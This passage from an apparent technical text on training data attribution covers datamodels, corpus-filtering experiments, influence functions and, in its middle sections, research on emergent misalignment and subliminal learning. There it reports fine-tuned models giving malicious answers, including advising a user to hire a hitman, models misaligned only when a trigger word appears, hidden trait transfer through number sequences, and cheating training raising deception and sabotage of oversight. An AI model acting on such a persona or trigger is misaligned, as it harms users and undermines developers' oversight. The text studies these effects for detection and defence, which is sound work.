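The formulas also showed that some predictions depend on few training images. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify it. Removing fewer than 40 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half. They retrained without the chosen images and confirmed the error in over 90% of cases. The best rival method would have had to remove more than 600 images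 to cause errors on the same fifth.

Training on random halves of the data helps somewhat with duplicates. In the example of a fact stated in two documents, a quarter of the random halves contain neither. Models trained with document A give the right answer with probability 0.9. Models trained without it average 0.5, because only half of them were trained with document B. A linear fit without a penalty therefore gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each. The weights sum to 0.8, which is the true effect of removing both documents, although each document's leave-one-out effect is zero.

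When subsets contain 90% of the data, each weight falls to 0.08, because B is nearly always present when A is missing. With ten copies of the fact and random halves of the data, each copy gets a weight of about 0.0016. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If most large subsets contain plenty of similar photographs, the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Smaller subsets reveal the effect of large groups, but they make it harder to isolate the few images that an unusual query depends on. No subset size is right for every query, so an experimenter has to decide what size of group to look for.

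It is surprising that a linear formula works at all. It cannot represent "either of these is enough", so it must be wrong in some cases, such as the duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues write that they have very little justification for assuming linearity beyond its success, and suggest that explaining this success may need a better theory of training. Theorists could try to derive this regularity, which was found with an engineering diagnostic.

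### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels take too much compute for most purposes, but retraining on a few hundred random subsets is enough to test a method that takes less. Park and colleagues introduced the usual test, the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter draws random subsets of equal size from the training set. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores it assigns to the subset's examples. The experimenter then trains a model on each subset and measures its output on the query. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs, usually averaged over many queries.

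Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and the experimenter trains on four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, D | 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, −1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 on average for a random one.

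Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable score. The score depends only on ranks, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change it. A method can therefore score high and still get the size of an effect wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the score concerns only shifts in the mean, and propose versions that compare variances or whole distributions.

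Duplicates are a problem here too. If ten documents state a fact, only about one in a thousand random halves of the training data will omit all ten. A test on 500 such subsets will probably include none without the fact, so it can't show whether a method detects the documents' combined effect.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Because nobody can pretrain a large language model hundreds of times, linguists train a few small ones and choose what to remove by its content. They filter every instance of a construction or fact out of the corpus, train a new model on the rest, and test it on what they removed. This avoids the problem of duplicates, provided the filter catches them all.

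Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the method to phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 of these in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. They tested models on 2,027 new phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable. A model got a phrase right if it scored the phrase higher than all four corrupted versions, one with the words in the wrong order and three with a word missing.

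Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time, and models that had never seen the construction were still right 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A random ranking of the five versions would put the correct one first 20% of the time, so 47% is well above chance either way. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

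The result is more convincing because of another control, in which models were trained on a corpus with the phrases put in an ungrammatical order, as in "ninety whopping a pages". These models scored only 37% on this order, which is less than the other models scored on an order they hadn't seen. Something else in the corpus must have supported the real construction.

Misra and Mahowald removed related constructions along with the original one, including plural measurements treated as singular, as in "a few days is all we need". This made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average under the models, and the loss of an equal amount of other text did not explain the drop. Models trained on the original construction generalised better when its adjectives, numbers and nouns were more varied, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned more from biographies in several wordings.

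Other filtering experiments gave similar results. *Filtered Corpus Training* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a range of grammatical phenomena. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which uses filtered corpora to test influence functions, describes the corpus in that study as 83 million words of Wikipedia. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the same method, gives the example of removing every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, then testing the new model on such sentences. The thesis found that filtering had only a small effect on models' judgements of grammaticality, and concluded that models can learn the rules from indirect evidence.

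Oba and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in an experiment that added sentences instead of removing them, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. Some of the added sentences put an invented word, X, in the pattern to be tested, such as "X loves herself". Others gave only indirect evidence, such as "X helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct sentences but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the filtering studies found real generalisation, or whether leftover local word patterns kept accuracy modestly above chance.

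For Misra and Mahowald's construction, the zero scores of the word-counting models are evidence against the simplest form of this suspicion, but they don't rule out patterns longer than four words. The tasks in the experiments also differ. After filtering, a model still has millions of sentences containing "days", "five" and "beautiful", and has to combine familiar words in an unfamiliar order. With an invented word, it has to learn the word from the few sentences the experimenters inserted. Both results could therefore be correct, because indirect evidence may be enough when there is a lot of it.

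### Facts without their sources

For facts, the natural passages to filter out are those that mention both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise this research. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of language models on factual questions correlates strongly with how often the two entities co-occur in the pretraining corpus. This correlation alone could have another cause, because entities that often co-occur also tend to be famous, and a corpus contains more of everything about famous entities.

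Retraining can separate these explanations. When Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained models on corpora from which they had removed or anonymised mentions of the entities, the models learned fewer of the facts, so the mentions do have a causal effect. But neither removing the co-occurrences nor retrieving the relevant documents fully accounted for what the models learned. Christoph and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models recalled some facts for which the researchers could match no co-occurrence in the corpus.

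Christoph and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may transfer knowledge from related facts, or it may have prior preferences among answers. For example, a model that guesses "Paris" as the birthplace of anyone with a French name will often be right without having learned anything about the person. An experimenter could estimate the effect of these preferences by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names. If the model gives the real person's correct answer just as often when asked about the invented people, it doesn't need a source document to produce that answer.

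Two entities can also appear together in the training data without the model learning the fact that connects them. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Zhang and others (2024) show that models tend to learn which entities appear together rather than how they are related. Counting shared mentions thus helps predict which facts a model will know, but it doesn't identify the documents the model learned them from.

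### Cost, leaks and side effects

The expense of retraining limits all of these experiments. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) name it and the randomness of training as main obstacles to evaluating attribution on generative models. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens in what they believe is the largest filtering study of grammar so far, but commercial models train on trillions. Small corpora also contain little evidence about most facts. Of 7,731 facts in one benchmark, only 601 had more than ten co-occurrences in those 5.6 billion tokens. A larger model might infer from indirect evidence what a small one can learn only from a direct statement, so results about which documents are necessary may not carry over to larger models.

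Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Misra and Mahowald checked theirs by hand and found that it caught 17 of 18 instances; the one it missed was apparently a typing error. They then assumed that it had missed 300. To test whether that many could explain their result, they left 300 instances of a wrong word order in the corpus in place of the real construction, and their conclusions held. Few studies of facts could do the same, since a writer can state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland without using either name. When a model still produces a fact after filtering, the experimenter has to consider whether the filter missed some statements of it before concluding that the model inferred it.

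Even a perfect filter would change the rest of the corpus. Deleting a sentence also removes its other words and facts, and makes the remaining text a larger share of the corpus. Misra and Mahowald repeated other utterances to keep the number of tokens constant. This kept the length of training equal but showed the model some text more often.

Deleting the same amount of text at random is a useful comparison. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) made this comparison for image generators and found that removing the images its method scored highest shifted the distribution of retrained models more than removing equally many random ones. This rules out the size of the deletion as the cause, but not the loss of other information in the deleted examples. For example, removing every passage that mentions both Warsaw and Poland also removes much of what the corpus contained about Polish history,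 and the retrained model may fail a question about the capital for that reason. For word embeddings, an experimenter could look for such side effects before retraining by recomputing Karkada and colleagues' matrix M for the filtered corpus.

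## Fine-tuning results that reading the data did not predict

A filtering experiment assumes that people can tell from a document's content which behaviour it might affect. Two fine-tuning experiments in 2025 showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. In one, models trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions about other subjects. In the other, models trained on lists of numbers began naming a particular animal as their favourite.

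### Insecure code and answers about everything else

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, extend an experiment they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for code and the response is insecure code with no comment or explanation. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

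On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the remaining answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In one, the fine-tuned model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. They chose the questions to bring out such answers, so these figures don't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

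Models fine-tuned in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Insecure code alone is not enough either, because models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the responses imply, since supplying a security hole is helpful only if the user asked for one. Both datasets contain the same insecure code, so someone who read only the responses could not tell which dataset was harmful.

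As another control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. This shows that the insecure-code models had not simply lost their safety training.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect, perhaps partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd responses, which the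 grader counted as incoherent.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning data that a language model wrote. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Training on real coding tasks in which the model learned to cheat did not produce broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

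### A persona, or an easier solution

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a "persona" that the model already contained before fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity. They picked the 1,000 or so features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then added each one to the original model's activity. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

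These features were selected partly for their effect on misalignment, so success on GPT-4o alone would be weak evidence. The same features also worked in several models fine-tuned on different data, which is stronger evidence. Some reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, also referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT" after training.

Wang and colleagues produced misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini through reinforcement learning, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. A reward is only a number, whereas six thousand written answers could contain many traces of the character who wrote them. The researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, which suggests that training on the insecure code had changed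 little else.

The persona account does not explain why training strengthens a broad feature when a model could fit the same data by writing insecure code without changing its other answers. Another explanation, which may compete with the persona account or add to it, is that training finds the general solution more easily. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of research on this question, the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was less affected by disturbances to the model, and separate fine-tuning runs converged on the same internal representation of it. The summary gives no figures, so this is weak support. The researchers also surveyed safety experts before the experiments, according to the summary, and the experts failed to predict the outcome.

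The theory of simple functions makes this explanation plausible. If a model already has a direction for "harmful assistant", it can fit 6,000 bad answers by moving along that direction, while a rule that applies only to code needs an extra condition. But models can learn a narrower rule when the data favor it. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message.

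The original models had not learned a completely general rule either. They gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply in the form of Python code, which made it more like the training data. Betley and colleagues found the same thing when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model that they had told to be "evil and misaligned". Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the number tasks. (This dataset did contain visible clues, such as 666 and 911.)

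Some critics suspected that safety training was responsible for the effect, perhaps because it teaches a model a sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the same model trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is hard to interpret, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both insecure and misaligned. Still, the result shows that safety training isn't necessary for the effect.

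The behaviour would be hard to trace to single examples. Betley and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples in a mixed dataset were insecure. When 6,000 examples all push the model the same way, the leave-one-out effect of any one of them is probably negligible, as it is for one of thousands of sentences about Paris.

### A favourite animal from number sequences

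Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is even harder to detect by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure. They give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and they discard any response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

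To measure the effect, they asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. Their results for a teacher with a preference for wolves show that the effect can be large but can also disappear easily. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

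| System prompt during testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in fine-tuning | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The system prompt in the first row is Qwen's default, which tells the model its name and that it is a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual words. For cats and eagles, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching them on at every other word produced very little. A developer who tested the student without its usual system prompt could easily miss the new preference.

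Filtering out words about wolves would achieve nothing, because the data contain no words. The numbers also don't seem to be a code that another reader could learn to decipher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing in other kinds of data. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally failed when the teacher and student started from different base models. The same file of numbers could change one model's favourite animal and leave another's unchanged, so the file alone doesn't explain what a student learns from it.

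### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how such transfer is possible. The version for squared loss is short. Suppose the teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's output on some input x, which can be about anything. Its loss is

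½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + d)‖².

Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the gradient of each output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. For a small change, the teacher's output differs from the original output by about Jd. The gradient of the student's loss at θ₀ is therefore −JᵀJd, and its first step with learning rate η is

s = ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

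d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is a squared length and can't be negative. The student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from one small gradient step on some loss L, then d points opposite to the gradient of L, so the student's step also lowers L or leaves it unchanged, to first order. The argument holds for a whole dataset too, because an average of matrices of the form JᵀJ has the same property.

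For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, a number output equal to a + b, and an animal output equal to a. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a by 0.1, so d = (0.1, 0), and the teacher's number output also rises by 0.1. For the number output, J = (1, 1), so JᵀJd = (0.1, 0.1). With η = 0.5, the student's step is (0.05, 0.05). The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and its animal output has risen by 0.05, although it was never trained on animals.

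A student with a different starting point has different gradients. If its animal output were −a instead of a, the same step would reduce its preference for cats. Its numbers would also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats, and training would correct all those differences at once.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's step but not its size. The overlap d · s may be zero or too small to notice. The guarantee also covers only the loss that the teacher's step was reducing, so the student's other behaviours may not change the way the teacher's did. For example, if a third output is a − 2b, the teacher's change raises it by 0.1, while the student's step lowers it by 0.05.

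The proof covers a single small step from θ₀. After that, the student's gradients are no longer those at the shared starting point, and the overlap could in principle become negative. The main language-model experiments also differ from the proof's setting. A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so there is no d, and the student learns from tokens sampled from the teacher rather than from its full output probabilities.

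### How far the theorem extends

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step. Their network for classifying handwritten digits had ten digit outputs and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the ten digit outputs. They then trained the student, which started from the same initial weights as the teacher, only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

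At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient that the student was following with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. This weak alignment, sustained over many steps, produced the entire effect: when they removed the overlapping part of the student's gradient, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, though it learned to match the extra outputs just as well as before. They also tried keeping the student close to the original model early in training, a countermeasure that had worked in small language models, but this lowered accuracy only to 49%.

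In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same experiment with a version of the neural tangent kernel that links the extra outputs to the digit outputs. The number of extra outputs limits the rank of this link, so with few of them the student can receive only part of the teacher's change. Li and colleagues also explain that random noise works better than real images because it affects the network's internal features more evenly and so reveals more of what the teacher learned. They show that the non-negative term in the one-step theorem is still present after many steps, alongside other terms that can be positive or negative.

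For cross-entropy, the logistic loss of language models, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive the corresponding result in a simplified case in which the teacher differs from the base model only by a steering vector d, and the student has to learn that vector from number sequences. The student's first step is then proportional to Fd, where

F = the average of JᵀΛJ over the training tokens,

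and Λ is the covariance matrix of the model's next-token probabilities. F is called the Fisher matrix. Like JᵀJ it has no negative eigenvalues, so again the step can't point against d. It can point in quite a different direction, however, because F magnifies the parts of d that strongly affect the numbers and shrinks the rest.

Further training corrects this distortion. After k steps, the student has recovered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the component of d along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. After 20 steps, this fraction is 88% if ηλ is 0.1, but only 2% if ηλ is 0.001. Chen and colleagues found that a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while one trained on the tokens the teacher had sampled fell well short even with tens of thousands.

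The reason is sampling noise. With N tokens, the useful part of the gradient along an eigenvector is proportional to λ, while the noise is proportional to √(λ/N). Their ratio grows as √(λN), so a direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same ratio. On this account, a few hundred sequences already contain the trait, and the rest of the data averages out the noise. New responses to the same prompts worked as well as new prompts, which supports this explanation.

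### Steering vectors and the limits of transfer

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain how a system prompt can act like a change to the parameters. They found that the prompt's effect on a model's activity is close to that of a single steering vector. The average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher pointed in a similar direction to the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the prompt was still in place. Removing the student's own vector after training eliminated more than half of the trait. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not account for everything.

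A steering vector for cats changes what a model writes about animals. It also slightly changes the numbers the model writes, in ways that are unrelated to the meaning of "cat" and differ from model to model. Blank and colleagues found that adding a vector from Qwen's own activity helped Qwen predict the numbers of a biased Qwen teacher. Adding the corresponding vector to OLMo, a model from another developer, made OLMo worse at predicting the same numbers, so training on them would not push a student from another family toward its own version of the vector.

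The theorem suggests that transfer should occur when all of a student's weights are free to change, but in language models it usually doesn't. Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models. Nief and colleagues found none either, and concluded that the phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion seems too narrow, because Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also induced strong transfer with explicit penalties that restrict how far the student changes, and Kitkana and Arora found transfer in digit classifiers with all weights trained. The failures are consistent with the theorem, which allows the overlap to be tiny. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes, and that a simple change that fits the numbers is more likely to produce the trait as well. If so, a developer who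 restricts fine-tuning as a precaution could make hidden transfer worse.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Traits passed between models that differed in their initial weights and pretraining corpus, and between models of different sizes, which can't share initial weights. In one set of experiments, a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These experiments were on-policy, which usually means that the student trains on text it has written itself, and the models had compatible tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The results therefore don't show that a fixed file of numbers would transfer a preference as widely. They do show that a shared starting point, which is a sufficient condition in the theorem, isn't necessary in practice.

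The transferred preferences are also less precise than the owl and cat examples suggest. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that a student's preference for items similar to the teacher's favourite also rose, often by more than its preference for the favourite itself. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that system prompts produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed altogether for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

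### Scoring data by a model's own activity

If the same data affect different models differently, a check on the data has to involve the model. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, make such a check possible before any fine-tuning. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The procedure collects the model's internal activity in two contrasting groups of cases, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages.

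To score a candidate training example, an engineer runs it through the model and measures how far the activity lies along this vector. The subject and format of an example also affect the activity, so it makes sense to subtract the activity for the model's own response to the same request. Suppose the persona vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the difference in activity is (1, 0.5), the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If the difference is (0.8, −0.6), the score is 0, although the difference is almost as large. We would expect a dataset with a high average score to push the model towards the trait.

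Using a model to score the code together with the user's request should catch some things that a keyword filter can't. Insecure code can be identical whether or not the user asked for it, but the model may process the two cases differently.

For subliminal learning, Blank and colleagues tested a related forecast. They added the steering vectors for 16 animals to Qwen, one at a time, and recorded how often the model then named the animal. That frequency predicted how often a student would name the animal after training on the numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. The forecast was wrong about peacocks at first. Their vector worked well, but the student showed no preference for them until it had made ten passes through the data; two were not enough. The test measures whether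 a trait could transfer from a teacher that has it, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular file of numbers came from such a teacher.

For that, the engineer could add the vector to the base model and check whether the model then predicts the file better. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that this would often work if the file came from the same model. The engineer would still have to guess the trait, since a check for "evil" would find nothing wrong with numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves. The problem is less serious for emergent misalignment, because one feature was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. In some cases, this feature's activation rose during training before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment.

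A warning is more useful if the engineer can act on it without discarding the data. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting persona vectors during or after fine-tuning changes how misaligned a model becomes. They also report that suppressing the unwanted activity during fine-tuning can substantially reduce misalignment.

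## How influence functions are derived and computed

An influence function uses gradients and curvature to estimate how a trained model's output would change if one example were left out of the training data, without retraining the model. It can be applied to any measurable output, whereas a persona vector can only score training data for a trait that someone has already named. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, working with models small enough for exact answers (one study from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

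### The derivation

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Deleting an example z changes this average abruptly, which is hard to analyse. Koh and Liang therefore change the weight of z gradually, by adding a small multiple ε of its loss:

R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = 0 is the original objective and ε = −1/n removes z completely. Let θ(ε) be the minimum for a given ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

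∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This is true for every ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, the chain rule gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂),

where H is the Hessian of R. This is the slope at ε = 0. The last step assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to ε = −1/n, which gives

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

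For a measurement m on a query, such as the model's loss on it, we multiply by the gradient of m:

change in m ≈ (1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the change from removing z, so the leave-one-out effect, which measures what including z contributes, has the opposite sign.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on many of those examples, so removing z moves the parameters only a little.

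### The mean of four numbers

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² for each, the best θ is their mean, 4. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. The gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Dividing this by H and by the number of points gives the estimated change in θ from removing 10, which is −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2.

The gap comes from treating the slope as constant. The minimizer of the reweighted objective is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), whose slope is 6 at ε = 0 but 10.7 at ε = −1/4. As the number 10 loses weight, its contribution to the curvature shrinks too. Koh and Liang's full derivation includes this effect at first but then drops it because it is of order ε². If we keep it, the curvature is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and the estimate becomes −1.5/0.75 = −2, which is exact.

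When we remove one number from a mean of n numbers, the simple estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million examples the error is negligible. The error grows when we remove a group. Removing both 3 and 10 changes the mean by −2.5, but the two estimates add up to −1.25. For a mean, the estimates are off by the same factor for every group of the same size, so the error doesn't change the groups' ranks or the linear datamodeling score.

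The ranks can also be wrong if one example supplies much of the curvature. In the earlier network f(x) = θx, removing example A moves θ from 2.6 to 1, and removing B moves it to 3. At the minimum, the gradients for A and B are −1.6 and 1.6, and the total Hessian is 5. The estimated changes in θ are therefore −0.32 for removing A and 0.32 for removing B. The influence function gives the two examples equal importance, although removing A actually changes θ four times as much as removing B.

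### One calculation for each query

With n training examples and p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which a program can do about as quickly as it can compute a gradient, without storing the matrix. An iterative solver uses these products to find H⁻¹∇m for the query. The program then takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each training example. On MNIST, with 55,000 training images, a solver that sampled one image at a time was accurate after fewer than 55,000 samples.

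Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a problem they had deliberately created in the training data. They trained a logistic regression on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten. Koh and Liang removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, they computed the influence of each training patient, and the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The model's weights alone did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

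### What neural networks violate

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. Neural networks usually don't.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, where the total gradient is zero. Engineers often stop earlier to save computing time or avoid overfitting, so the parameters would still move if training continued on the same data. The derivation also assumes only one minimum. A network with more parameters than examples usually has many, so retraining from a random start may end far from the original solution.

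Finally, the Hessian must have an inverse, which it doesn't if the loss is completely flat in some direction. This happens even in a single mode of the deep linear network. Any p and q whose product is s fit the mode perfectly, for instance 1 and 3 or 2 and 1.5 when s = 3. The loss is flat along the curve of these solutions, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at each of them. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues.

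Practitioners repair the Hessian in two ways. The first, damping, adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies a gradient along a flat direction by 100 instead of by infinity. Deng and colleagues note that the accuracy of the estimates depends on λ and that there is no clear standard for choosing it. The second replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's output as linear in its parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

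Koh and Liang found that influence functions could remain accurate despite these violations. They tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and used damping. For each of the 100 most influential images, they compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change after further training without that image. The correlation was 0.86.

### The charge of fragility

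Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of test on many networks and found that the success did not generalise. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Replacing the exact Hessian with a sampled estimate made little difference, so the approximate solver was not the main problem.

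For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network the size of Koh and Liang's but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it was much lower for training images with moderate influence than for the most influential ones. On CIFAR-10, some networks did better without weight decay.

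Their test on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, gave correlations below 0.15. But the standard of comparison was unreliable in this test. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes on all the training images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on another. Changes of this size could hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

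Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still called the reason for the fragility unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, although a detailed explanation had been proposed by then.

### The proximal Bregman response function

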